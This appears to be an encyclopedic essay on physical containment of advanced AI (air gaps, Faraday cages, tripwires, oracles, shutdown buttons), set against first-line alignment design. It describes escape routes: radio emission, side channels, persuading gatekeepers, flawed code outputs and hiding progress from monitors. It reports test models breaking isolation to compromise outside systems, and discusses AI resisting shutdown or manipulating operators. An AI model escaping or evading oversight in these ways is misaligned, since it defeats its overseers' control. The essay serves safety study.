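# Air gaps and radio shielding as fallback precautions for advanced AI

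## What air gaps, radio shielding and other fallback precautions are

Air gaps and radio shielding are physical precautions that cut an artificial intelligence (AI) system off from the outside world while its makers build and test it. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and outside networks. Radio isolation blocks radio signals into and out of the hardware, usually with a conducting enclosure, the Faraday cage. Armies and intelligence services used both long before anyone proposed them for AI, chiefly to stop people stealing secrets. For an AI under development they have a further purpose: to hold the system in if it turns out to want something its makers did not intend. ("Want" is shorthand. It means that the system's behaviour steers towards some outcome, whatever does or does not go on inside it.)

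For years, people explored these precautions through thought experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its most capable models would no longer have internet access during training. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the change followed a series of incidents. OpenAI's later account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, places containment at the research stage, before the alignment tests and close monitoring that begin when staff start using a model.

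First-line design means building an AI that does not want to do harm or get around its safety measures, whatever power it gains. A fallback precaution is meant to limit harm only if first-line design fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls such measures "backstops" in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which he contributed much of the AI material. An air gap is a fallback if developers have good reason to think their AI is safe without it. Otherwise it is their main defence, even if they call it a fallback.

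Suppose a company trains an AI to write software on computers with no internet connection, and a technician plugs in the wrong cable, which gives the AI internet access. The outcome depends partly on the AI's goals and partly on what other barriers are in place.

### The physical picture

Isolation means cutting the physical and network connections between an AI's computers and the outside world. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information can enter or leave the isolated system. A network cable is a channel, and so is the screen where an engineer reads the AI's answers. The machine's power consumption is also a channel in principle, if somebody outside can measure it.

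An air gap closes the ordinary network channels, so an AI behind it cannot send messages to strangers, rent computers or copy itself to another machine by the usual routes. It is a condition that people have to maintain, and one wrongly connected cable ends it. An air gap can surround many computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI systems, specifies an air-gapped network that may span several distant buildings, with encrypted links between them. The network contains smaller enclaves for the machines that handle a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them has the model.

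A Faraday cage is a conducting enclosure that weakens radio signals but does not eliminate them. Electronic circuits give off faint radio waves as their currents change, so even a computer with no antenna or wireless card transmits weakly. When a wave reaches the cage, it moves free electrons in the metal, and their movement produces a field that largely cancels the wave on the far side. Mesh can replace solid sheet if its holes are much smaller than the wavelength, which is about 30 centimetres for a signal at one gigahertz, in the range that mobile phones use. The cage also needs openings for electricity, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues pair radio shielding with conditioning of the power supply. They also ask for shielded racks around the machines that process the protected models.

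An AI is of no use if nobody can question it or read its output, so some channels have to stay open, but restricting inputs and outputs can narrow them. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe "boxing", the older name for the whole approach, as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. The liaison might see only plain text, or only a yes or a no. Hardware can also impose limits. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Output limits make it harder to copy large files out and leave less room to manipulate the person reading. Input limits are meant to keep out poisoned training data and hidden instructions. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until software and human reviewers have checked it, but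 they concede that the best available detection methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

Most of this engineering is meant to stop human thieves. The attacker in the SL5 draft is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from its makers', as a form of insider threat and expect the defences to overlap substantially, but the draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

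### Three jobs for a fallback

The obvious purpose of the air gap and the cage is to prevent contact with the outside, which they do when they work. After the technician's mistake, the air gap no longer does this, and any remaining protection has to come from elsewhere.

A fallback can also gain time and make it more likely that someone notices a breach. The SL5 draft includes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, comes to 8 trillion bits. At a million bits a second, copying it out would take 8 million seconds, or about three months, which leaves a long time to spot the traffic. The cap is much less effective against short messages, since a hundred words would get through in a few thousandths of a second.

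Tripwires are a more direct means of detection. A tripwire shuts the system down, or alerts its operators, at a sign of dangerous activity. One version is a dummy network port that appears to give the AI an internet connection and stops the machine if the AI tries to use it. This lets developers stage the technician's mistake on purpose, as a test. *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, discusses tripwires at some length. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the book, makes the fair point that boxing and tripwires seem mainly to stall a very capable AI, and that a less careful developer elsewhere may build an unconstrained one in the meantime. The delay is still useful if somebody uses it to find a better solution.

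The remaining precautions limit the damage once contact has happened. Yudkowsky's example, in Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, is a big red lever in the computing centre that cuts off all the electricity. The lever affects only the machines in the building. If the AI has already copied itself elsewhere, the damage depends on the state of the world it has reached. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore separates an AI's local environment, such as the security inside its laboratory, from the broader one. His *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* includes measures for the broader environment, such as better cybersecurity, better defences against biological attack, and international coordination for responding to an AI that has escaped.

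OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 cover all three jobs. Training takes place offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism for research jobs halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how much the model can do in that time.

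Every fallback depends on a capability estimate, a judgement of the most that a system can do. A barrier that would hold an AI with the skills of a competent programmer might not hold a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If developers use the same estimate to design the air gap, the monitoring and the halt mechanism, and that estimate is too low, all three may fail together. Engineers call the failure of several protections for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

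Industries such as aviation and nuclear power make judgements of this kind with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases of that standard as a goal, but says the rigour of those industries will be hard to match for AI.

### Why an AI might seek outside access

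An AI can have reason to seek internet access even if nobody gave it that goal. The software-writing AI's goal is to produce working programs, and a connection would help it look up documentation, borrow computing power or try its code on real systems. It could also keep a copy of itself running elsewhere in case somebody switched the original off before the work was done. An AI working on protein chemistry or share trading would have nearly the same uses for a connection. This pattern, in which very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, is usually called instrumental convergence.

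In Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, Yudkowsky describes the mechanism in terms of search. A capable AI with a task looks through possible plans for one that achieves it. A clever enough AI that looks for any way to fetch coffee will by default also look for ways to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The search for ways to avoid shutdown is part of the search for ways to fetch coffee, so it is hard to remove by forbidding one plan at a time.

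An AI won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power lists other conditions that must also hold. The AI's plans must actually drive its behaviour, and it must know enough about the world to see the opportunity. It must care at least a little about outcomes, over a long enough period to benefit from the gain. An AI whose coding task ends in ten minutes, for example, may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would be useful. The AI must also judge that breaking the rules is better, all things considered, than its best option within them.

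That last comparison takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to get out succeeds. Let *S* be the value of success to the AI, minus whatever it dislikes about the steps on the way, *F* the value of failure, and *N* the value of the best option within the rules. With *S* greater than *F*, the attempt is worth making when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or equivalently *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

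If *S* = 100, *N* = 40 and *F* = 0, a failed attempt carries no penalty, and the AI needs a chance of success, *p*, above 40 per cent for an attempt to be worthwhile. If detection adds a penalty for failure, so that *F* is, say, −100, the threshold rises to 70 per cent. An air gap lowers *p*, monitoring lowers both *p* and *F*, and first-line design shapes what the AI values in the first place. When the technician plugs in the cable, *p* may jump from almost zero to almost one, and the AI's restraint then depends almost entirely on its motives.

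There is some evidence that AI systems try to reach beyond their own environment without being told to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, in internal tests of hacking ability under reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that nobody had told them to target. The episode fits the argument but only weakly supports its general form, because the tests were about hacking and a break-in was close to the assigned task. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also disputes how much the mathematical versions of the argument establish.

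### Origins, and three vocabularies for one divide

Proposals to box an AI came before any system that might have needed it. Yudkowsky tested the idea with a game over text chat, in which one person played the AI and another played a gatekeeper who could release it. As the AI, he and a later player, Justin Corwin, persuaded the gatekeeper to release them in many games, but not all. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines how dangerous an AI that only answers questions would be and whether boxing it would help.

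Bostrom's book gathered these ideas into a system. It also made the much-repeated suggestion of putting the AI inside a metal mesh, in case it learns to send radio signals with its own circuitry. Bostrom offered this partly as a warning. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asks how many readers had thought of the radio problem before somebody mentioned it. If this problem is so easy to miss, there may be others.

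Bostrom divides ways of controlling a superintelligence into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists methods in each class. Capability control includes boxing, tripwires, "stunting" (running the AI on inferior hardware or data) and incentives, which make the AI depend on rewards that humans control. Motivation selection includes writing ethical rules into the AI, teaching it to keep within set bounds ("domesticity"), giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules, and starting from a mind that is already benign, such as a human brain. In the case of the wrong cable, the missing air gap was a form of boxing, while domesticity would have kept the AI from using the connection.

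Yudkowsky divides the same subject into directing, limiting and opposing an AI, and Arbital illustrates each with internet access. A directed AI that gets online does good things there because it wants to and understands which actions have good results. A limited AI does nothing with the connection because its programmers have not yet allowed it to think about the internet. Opposing an AI means assuming it would do wrong if it could and trying to stop it from succeeding, for example with an air gap and a Faraday cage around the processors. Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on directing and limiting, and to add opposing measures afterwards.

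Carlsmith treats motivation control and option control as two ends of a spectrum. Societies limit crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects AI safety to rely on a similar mixture, at least for systems short of superintelligence.

| | Works on what the AI wants or thinks about | Works on what the AI can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Motivation selection | Capability control |
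| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | Directing, limiting | Opposing |
| Carlsmith | Motivation control | Option control |

The columns match only roughly. Limiting sounds like capability control because it restricts what the AI does, but it works through the AI's own design and would still work if the AI were connected to a network. Bostrom counts boxing as capability control, whereas Carlsmith reserves that term for limits on the AI's own abilities and classes boxing as control of the AI's environment. Carlsmith's option control also includes making cooperation more attractive to the AI, which doesn't involve a barrier.

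Yudkowsky's "opposing" precautions are also commonly called "adversarial", a term that is easy to misread. It means that a precaution is designed to stop the AI from succeeding if the AI turns out to be an opponent, and it doesn't imply that the AI is one. A Faraday cage is adversarial even around a harmless system. The red lever on the power supply is also adversarial, because it would work whether the AI liked it or not. An off-switch that the AI itself wants its operators to have is not adversarial.

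## The view that design comes first and isolation is only a fallback

In a group of Arbital pages from about 2016 and 2017, Yudkowsky argued that design should come first. No AI of the time could have tested an air gap. He was writing for the people who would one day build systems with general abilities, perhaps far beyond human ones. Throughout the pages he applied the non-adversarial principle, which says that designers should build an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators.

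Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that designers should first ask how to build an AI that wants its off-switch to exist, and then how to guard the switch against the AI. Likewise, they should first ask how to build an AI that would do nothing on the internet if it got access, and then how to cut it off.

His slogan is "niceness is the first line of defense". On Arbital he defends it partly by arguing that barriers distract designers from the harder job of imagining an AI that would want to do no harm however much power it had. He therefore asks them to design as if the barriers did not exist.

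### Why an AI should not be looking for a way out

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the claim that whatever happens inside a computer is "our fault and our choice". Every operation happens because somebody chose to run a program, and if the program rewrites itself, the new version is still a consequence of the old one. If an AI is trying to outwit its makers, they set that attempt in motion. When the technician plugs in the wrong cable and the software-writing AI uses it to get out, the cable is the second mistake, after the decision to run a program that would take advantage of it.

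If an AI is pictured as a search through possible plans, putting an air gap around one that wants internet access means letting it search for a route while trying to ensure that it finds none. Yudkowsky considers the design a failure at that point, whether or not the AI ever gets out. He remarks that nobody building a toaster adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast again. At best, the makers are paying for computing power to run a search they want to fail.

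Could they simply make sure that the search comes up empty? Designers can block the routes they have thought of, and they can test those blocks one at a time. Passing every test doesn't show that the list of routes is complete. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* borrows some notation from mathematical logic, as a metaphor, to explain why this makes security harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge builder has to establish a statement of the form

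∃*d* Works(*d*),

which means that there is some design *d* that works. Finding one such bridge finishes the job. Somebody securing a computer has to establish

∃*d* ∀*a* Fails(*a*, *d*),

which means that there is some design *d* against which every attack *a* fails. The "every" covers all the attacks that the opponent can think of. If the opponent is an AI more capable than its makers, some of those attacks may never have occurred to them.

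An imaginary conversation on the same page shows how easily people miss a route. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right password. He proves mathematically that it can reply only "Yep" or "Nope". He then puts the machine in a fortress with its own generator, behind a door with 12 keys. A cryptographer tells him that the password is probably easy to extract, because the machine's response time depends slightly on the password. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies, not their timing. Security engineers call this kind of unintended leak a side channel. The cryptographer compares the fortress to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which an intruder will walk round however high it is.

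Yudkowsky mentions that an AI might send radio signals with its circuits or persuade an operator to release it, but he points out that designers can prepare for both now that he has described them. He worries most about escape routes that no human would think of, so he can't give an example of one. This makes his argument hard to refute, and just as hard to measure, because unimagined routes can't be counted. It is strongest if the AI is far more capable than its makers. If the AI is only as skilled as a competent programmer, a good team of security experts might well anticipate most of the routes it would find.

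Even if an air gap blocks every route, its makers can't be confident that it does, so they are depending on a result they can't check. That is why Yudkowsky says that running a search for a route is a mistake even if it finds none.

The step about responsibility is the easiest of these to accept, but it settles the least. An AI's behaviour does follow from what its makers ran, but they may be unable to foresee it. Developers of current systems write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the results score well, rather than writing the finished model line by line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that if the problem is rich enough and the search for solutions powerful enough, the solution may itself be a system that pursues a goal. The makers can then go wrong in two ways. They may score the wrong thing, and the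 system that scores well may be pursuing something other than what they scored.

Yudkowsky had considered this. In the comments under Arbital's page on the safety mindset, a critic distinguishes the worry that a system will do too well at the goal its makers set from the worry that it will end up with a different goal. The person replying, evidently Yudkowsky since he defends the page's claims as his own, says that ending up with a different goal is the default. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people need technical training even to understand that criterion, and most who understand it feel no loyalty to it.

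This makes the danger more serious, but it also weakens a question Yudkowsky asks designers of unsafe AI: why not write different code instead? A developer who has trained a model with the wrong goal may have no faulty line of code to change, and training it again may produce another wrong goal. The non-adversarial principle still makes sense as an aim, but it is much harder to follow under these conditions.

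### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page last updated in April 2016, Yudkowsky applies the principle to a particular design by asking whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If it would, he wants its designers to treat that as a bug, however unlikely they think it is that the AI will gain such power.

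Yudkowsky uses an analogy from rocket software to explain why the test is useful even though no machine will be omnipotent. Suppose engineers at NASA discover that a certain alignment of four planets would crash their code and make the rocket's engines explode. They would fix the fault even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years. Correct software doesn't blow up the rocket under any alignment, so the engineers now know that their code handles some general case wrongly. The same error might occur in much more common circumstances.

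An AI that would do harm if it had unlimited power already prefers some harmful outcome to every acceptable one, and lacks only the means to bring it about. Its makers are relying on guesses about which facts it can't learn and which options it will never have. Yudkowsky doesn't want such guesses to be "load-bearing", meaning that the AI's safety should not collapse if one of them is false.

He accepts that such strictness would waste money on a word processor that nobody uses for anything critical, where the company can wait for a customer to complain. He thinks it is right for a hundred-million-dollar space probe, for the control rods of a nuclear reactor, and above all for an advanced AI, because in those cases people can't wait to learn from the first failure. He adds that even software written to that standard sometimes fails, but that with a lower standard it would have no chance of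 working the first time.

The test identifies what developers need to know, but the analogy is less helpful about how to find it out. The rocket engineers can feed the planetary positions into their program, watch it crash, and repair it. Developers can't make an AI omnipotent to see what it does, so they have to work out what it would do by understanding its design. With a trained model, they may not know its goals well enough to do this.

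The test is less demanding than it first appears. An AI can pass by noticing that something strange has happened, suspending itself and waiting, even if it couldn't use unlimited power wisely. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a design in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button when they see one. That works only if no gain comes faster than a person can react. He would rather the AI detect the new ability itself and pause until its programmers approve it.

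OpenAI's mechanism for stopping a model's output within 35 seconds illustrates why that assumption matters. According to *The Problem*, a later overview of the dangers of advanced AI, a modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. If an AI thought ten million times faster than a person, 35 seconds would be worth about 11 years to it. Switching speed is a poor guide to speed of thought, so the true figure could be far smaller. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's later list of reasons for pessimism, argues more generally that, by default, nothing guarantees events will move slowly enough for people to respond. A design that passes the omnipotence test would be safe however fast the AI thought.

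Whitelisting is his other example. A blacklist forbids certain actions and permits all others, while a whitelist permits only the actions on it. When the technician plugs in the cable, an AI working under a blacklist gains every online action that nobody thought to forbid, but an AI under a whitelist gains none until somebody approves them. The whitelist has to shape the AI's own planning, because an external filter would be one more barrier to get around. Yudkowsky restates the test on Arbital, saying that designers should plan as though the AI simply will get internet access on some random Tuesday.

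### Designing first and shielding afterwards

In this plan, designers first assume that every fallback precaution will fail, and try to build an AI that stays harmless, or fails safely, whatever it learns or becomes able to do. They then assume that this design has failed and add, as fallbacks, any realistic measures that might still prevent a total catastrophe.

The designers set no upper limit on the AI's power during the first stage, but during the second they may assume that it has realistic abilities and can't break what they believe to be the laws of physics. They have to assume some limit, because no barrier would be worth building against an omnipotent opponent. A capability estimate therefore belongs in the second stage. Yudkowsky calls trying to work out an agent's real powers a reasonable project, especially if fallbacks depend on the answer, but he objects to a design that is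 safe only if the estimate is right.

His worked example concerns unapproved communication. The designers first try to build an AI that doesn't want to open any channel to the outside world that they haven't checked. If they succeed, the software-writing AI will leave the technician's cable alone, even if the connection would help it finish its program. The designers then imagine that they were wrong and the AI has started to want a channel of its own, so they put the hardware inside a Faraday cage and make sure there are no mobile-phone masts nearby.

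Both measures are meant to stop the AI from sending a message that nobody approved, but they depend on different facts. The first depends on what the AI wants, so it would work just as well on an unshielded computer beside a phone mast. The cage depends on physics, good maintenance and the capability estimate, and it can't stop a message that the AI sends through the screen where an engineer reads its answers. If the designers had started with the cage, they might never have worked out whether the AI wanted to communicate, because the question would have seemed unimportant.

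Yudkowsky says on Arbital that it would probably still be wise to air-gap an AI under development, however clever or strong its design seems, because even the best plans go wrong. He thinks it would be careless to call the AI safe and connect it to the internet. This advice is compatible with the argument about searches, which shows only that people can't be sure an air gap will hold. It may still hold, and if the design has failed, a barrier with some chance of working is better than none.

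He does not extend this to every barrier. Arbital's page on the safety mindset says that putting an AI in a concrete bunker laced with explosives may or may not be a sensible and cost-effective precaution. So developers have to judge each fallback by its price and likely benefit.

Yudkowsky compares the air gap to the containment shell of a nuclear power station. Engineers build the shell in case the reactor core melts, but they design the reactor so that the shell should never be needed. He thinks an AI developer should likewise design a system that would be safe without the air gap, and then add the air gap anyway. The developer should not conclude that design flaws matter little because the air gap is there.

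Yudkowsky doesn't appeal to how well real containment shells have performed. Engineers can model the heat and pressure of molten fuel and build a shell with a margin to spare. The fuel can burn through concrete, but it doesn't look for the weakest place, whereas a capable AI with the wrong motives might look for whatever its designers left out of their model. The comparison therefore supports his order of priorities better than it supports any particular level of confidence in an air gap.

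Under this plan, a blocked escape attempt also shows that the design is flawed, because an AI with a sound design would never try to get out. Yudkowsky says that the developers should be crying "What?" and tracking down which of their strong-seeming assumptions has failed. Suppose the technician's cable leads to a dummy port, and the AI tries to use it. One team might record a success for its tripwire and restart the system. A team following Yudkowsky would keep the system off and ask what it had misunderstood about the AI's goals or training. Although its tripwire worked, the first team has put back into service a faulty AI, and the fault could appear elsewhere, such as in the programs the AI writes for customers.

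Computer security offers some support for taking harmless-looking failures this seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for high security, treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, even an exotic one, because a program that crashes has gone outside its intended bounds. Arbital also quotes the story of companies that sent automatic emails with a false return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control, assuming that any replies would do no harm. Somebody then registered the domain and received the replies and undelivered messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq.

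Yudkowsky's rule is hard to meet for a company such as OpenAI, whose models have already crossed barriers during tests. If the developers expect further attempts, one would hardly surprise them, and by his standard that means they have no first-line design they trust and the air gap is their main defence.

### What a shutdown button would require

An off-switch gives the non-adversarial principle its clearest test, because the task sounds so simple. Yudkowsky considers an AI that carries out limited tasks and has a button that suspends it to disk, which means saving its state and stopping it. On Arbital he lists what such an AI would have to want, or not want, for the button to involve no conflict:

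- It wants the button to exist.
- It wants to be suspended once somebody has pressed it.
- It wants the button's state to follow the operators' decisions as they make them.
- It does not want to influence those decisions, either towards pressing or against it.
- It does not want anything apart from an orderly suspension to happen, or fail to happen, after the press.

The fourth condition is hard to meet. Suppose an AI that fetches coffee assigns a value of 10 to delivering it and 0 to being suspended. It does better if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to reassure its operators even when they ought to be worried. If the designers raise the value of suspension to 12, the AI does better if somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to alarm the operators. If the designers set both values at 10, the AI gains nothing by influencing the operators, but it also has no reason to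 keep the button working.

Researchers call this last idea utility indifference. According to Arbital, a known flaw of the proposal is that it isn't reflectively stable. A property is reflectively stable if an AI that could rewrite itself would choose to keep it. An AI might satisfy the designers' conditions at first, then remove them while improving its own code.

Adding special rules one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. If designers make the AI value the button's existence, it can still prefer that nobody ever presses it. They might then make it want the button pressed whenever the humans want that, but this gives it a reason to ensure that the humans never want to press it. If they add a desire to shut down once the button is pressed, the AI may first create another agent to fetch the coffee. Yudkowsky calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers rule out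 one plan, the AI tends to settle on the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover.

Designers could try to build an AI that never thinks about the button. This would be an example of what Yudkowsky calls limiting, and it would require that none of the AI's plans or models of the world reflect the button's existence. But the button has wires, operators look at it, and work stops when somebody presses it, so an AI that is good at explaining its surroundings will tend to arrive at an explanation that includes the button. Yudkowsky says it is not yet clear how to divide the world into subjects so that a general search for good explanations leaves one of them out.

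For these reasons he calls the implementation of his principle "a major open problem". This is a serious admission, since he wants developers to rely on first-line design and did not know how to achieve it even for a single button. Taken strictly, his position implies that nobody should run a sufficiently powerful AI until somebody has solved the problem. He comes close to saying so when he writes that the winning move in a contest with a superhuman opponent is not to play. A company that intends to run the AI anyway gets much less help from him. It knows its fallbacks are second best but has nothing better to rely on first, and the two-stage rule doesn't specify how strong the fallbacks need to be.

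### How much power a safe design must survive

Commenters on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* briefly discuss how extreme its assumptions should be. The first imagines an AI system with many interacting parts, or a world with many AI systems, and asks whether the test requires safety even if one of them becomes all-knowing while the others do not. For example, an AI that writes software might work under a second AI that checks its code. Applying the test would then mean asking what happens if the writer becomes vastly more capable than the checker.

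The commenter thinks that safety under such conditions would be nice to have but ambitious, and isn't convinced that it matters much, because other AI systems would be helping to design the new ones and would probably notice a large difference in power before it became dangerous. On this view, the value of preparing for extreme differences depends on how likely they are. The commenter also anticipates the reply that if a system fails when the gap is large enough, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough, but doesn't find this very compelling if people can state fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

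The second participant answers the opening question with a firm yes. The participant argues that if a system behaves badly when part A becomes too much smarter than part B, its designers should have made it detect the gap and limit A, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way, and asks what mechanism would otherwise keep the system safe. A third person observes that "Paul" had called the situation unlikely but never called it safe.

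The surviving copies of the exchange are unsigned. "Paul" is almost certainly Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was active on the site. Christiano (2015) signed a comment there in December, saying he was surprised by how confident other readers were about a claim concerning very powerful AI. The reply to him is probably Yudkowsky's, judging by its position and manner. It also matches a disagreement that Yudkowsky (2015) described under his own name a few days after Christiano's signed comment. Yudkowsky compares building a smarter-than-human AI to building a space shuttle that one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. He says Paul doesn't share the feeling that enough minor-seeming structural faults add up to "automatic death", but warns that this may be a caricature of their dispute. Nothing identifies the third commenter.

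The two main participants are partly answering different questions, as the third noticed. Christiano, if it was he, was estimating how often a large gap would occur, while the reply was about what a competent designer should do whether or not one occurs. Similarly, a rocket engineer can fix code that fails only when the planets line up, even while agreeing that they won't line up for a century.

The proposed repair requires the system to notice when A has moved too far ahead of B. To do that, it has to estimate A's capabilities, and under the omnipotence test designers shouldn't depend on such estimates. A sufficiently capable A might also conceal its progress. If designers assume that a well-designed A wouldn't want to, they can rely on the monitor only as long as the first-line design has worked. The monitor would still catch an honest system that had improved by accident, or a dishonest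 one that was not yet good at hiding its progress.

The repair also takes effort that could go elsewhere. A commenter on Arbital's page about the safety mindset, probably Christiano again, discusses his disagreements with MIRI and argues that the choice is usually between failing for one reason and failing for another, rather than between extra work and failure. Some proposals for controlling AI would make systems a hundred times as expensive, or would work only if AI developed in one particular and unlikely way. He regards such defects as probable deal-breakers and wants to correct them first. He would leave flaws that look troubling mainly to someone with a security mindset until researchers had a better idea of which approaches could work at all. He guesses that the same order would have suited early cryptography.

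He describes the disagreement, which is mostly about timing, as relatively mild. He says the case for dealing with the exotic flaws immediately seems to depend on claims about future AI progress that he finds implausible, especially claims of a very fast rise in ability. If abilities rise gradually and developers can measure them, there will be time to tighten a design after its weaknesses appear. But the first flaw developers encounter may be an exotic one if abilities can rise sharply between measurements.

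## The view that isolation will fail against a far more capable system

Yudkowsky recommends an air gap as a second layer, although he doubts that anyone could be sure it would work. Other writers go further and argue that a superintelligence would eventually get out of any enclosure people could build, or would get what it wanted without leaving. Much of their case starts from the fact that people build an AI in order to use it, rather than from weaknesses in the physical barriers.

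### The dilemma of use

An AI must send out answers to be useful, and it affects the world when people act on them. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* describes complete isolation in a Faraday cage as an extreme outcome, because people would give up the enormous benefits the machine might have brought.

Suppose the technician never plugs in the wrong cable and the air gap around the software-writing AI is perfect. The company still wants the programs the AI writes, so an engineer carries them out and installs them on customers' networked computers. If a program contains a flaw that serves the AI's purposes and no reviewer notices it, the harm happens even though the air gap never failed.

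In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, considers the most limited system of this kind, an oracle. An oracle is a confined AI that only answers questions in text and has no means of moving physical objects. Armstrong compares a superintelligent oracle to a committee of extremely clever and persuasive people who work together perfectly at high speed, and concludes that confinement alone would not make it safe. It might persuade someone to release it. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off, whatever it did, in which case it would not need to escape.

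Narrower outputs help with part of this. Armstrong considers an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, so a thousand replies hold less than 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of English. A manipulative conversation would take far longer at that rate. If the oracle may give a probability to three significant figures, each reply carries about ten bits, but people would need fewer follow-up questions.

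The number of bits in an oracle's answer is a poor measure of its effect. A government might ask whether a vaccine is safe and give it to 50 million people because the oracle replied "yes". Armstrong accepts that limiting an oracle to short answers would not stop it from steering human affairs through their content.

He has more hope for checking. People could restrict their questions to ones they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers. They would choose the sample after the oracle had replied, so that it couldn't behave well only on the answers that would be checked. If a thousand sampled answers were all correct, the true share of bad ones would probably be below 0.3 per cent, since a higher share would have produced at least one bad answer in the sample about 95 times in 100. That record is excellent for most purposes but less reassuring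 if the oracle needs only one bad answer to succeed, because a check of 1,000 answers out of 10,000 would miss a single bad one nine times in ten. The method also excludes questions that only a superintelligence could answer, so the benefit would be limited to speed.

Armstrong thinks limiting the inputs does even less, because people can't tell how much a question gives away. He appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No procedure can calculate it for all data, but a superintelligence would approximate it better than people could, and so might find patterns in a question that the people who wrote it missed. Danaher reports for the IEET that Bostrom has a similar worry about an AI that sees only facts about peptide chemistry, because even such narrow data might imply a good deal about the outside world.

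The dilemma applies to every useful machine, including a pocket calculator, so it doesn't by itself show that a machine is dangerous. The danger comes when people act on answers they can't judge. Experienced programmers can review code written by an AI about as skilled as they are, though they will miss some things. They would be much less able to review code that relied on ideas nobody had thought of before.

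### Bostrom's prediction

In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would get out of its box sooner or later. He concluded that researchers should work out how to make one that would still be safe when it escaped, because it shared human values. In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he goes further, saying that people can't expect to keep such a machine locked up "forever, or even for a short time".

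The two statements have very different consequences for anyone deciding whether to build an air gap. "Sooner or later" could be true of almost any barrier that people have to maintain. If a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of failing each month, the chance that it has held is 89 per cent after one year and 30 per cent after ten, and it keeps falling towards zero. A developer who needs the barrier only for a year of testing might accept the 11 per cent risk of failure. "Even for a short time" implies a monthly risk close to 100 per cent, and only something about the machine's abilities could make it that high.

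According to Danaher, Bostrom's chapter on control contains few objections to physical containment beyond the lost usefulness, the chance of unnoticed weaknesses, and the false sense of security it may create. Bostrom is much more sceptical about controlling what the AI learns and communicates, because a human has to read the output and a clever AI might manipulate that person. Combining physical and informational barriers would not solve this, because any interaction with a human compromises the isolation.

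He sees a similar problem with stunting an AI's hardware or data. Too much stunting produces another dumb piece of software, and too little leaves an AI that can overcome its handicap. Tripwires seem more useful to him, particularly during development, but he thinks an advanced AI might get round them in unforeseen ways.

Armstrong makes much the same distinction about "honey-pots", forbidden resources, such as the dummy network port, that developers leave within an AI's reach to see whether it takes them. He thinks they are important for catching betrayal early in an AI's development but nearly useless once it is superintelligent. He writes that the apple in the garden of Eden was a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve were dumb, and that if they had been smarter than God, they would have avoided such an obvious trap.

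These arguments depend on a difference in ability and become stronger as that difference grows, but neither Bostrom nor Armstrong calculates how large it has to be for isolation to fail. Bostrom allows that limits on what an AI can do could be useful in the first stages of building one, so his pessimism doesn't apply to the weakest systems.

### What the halting problem rules out

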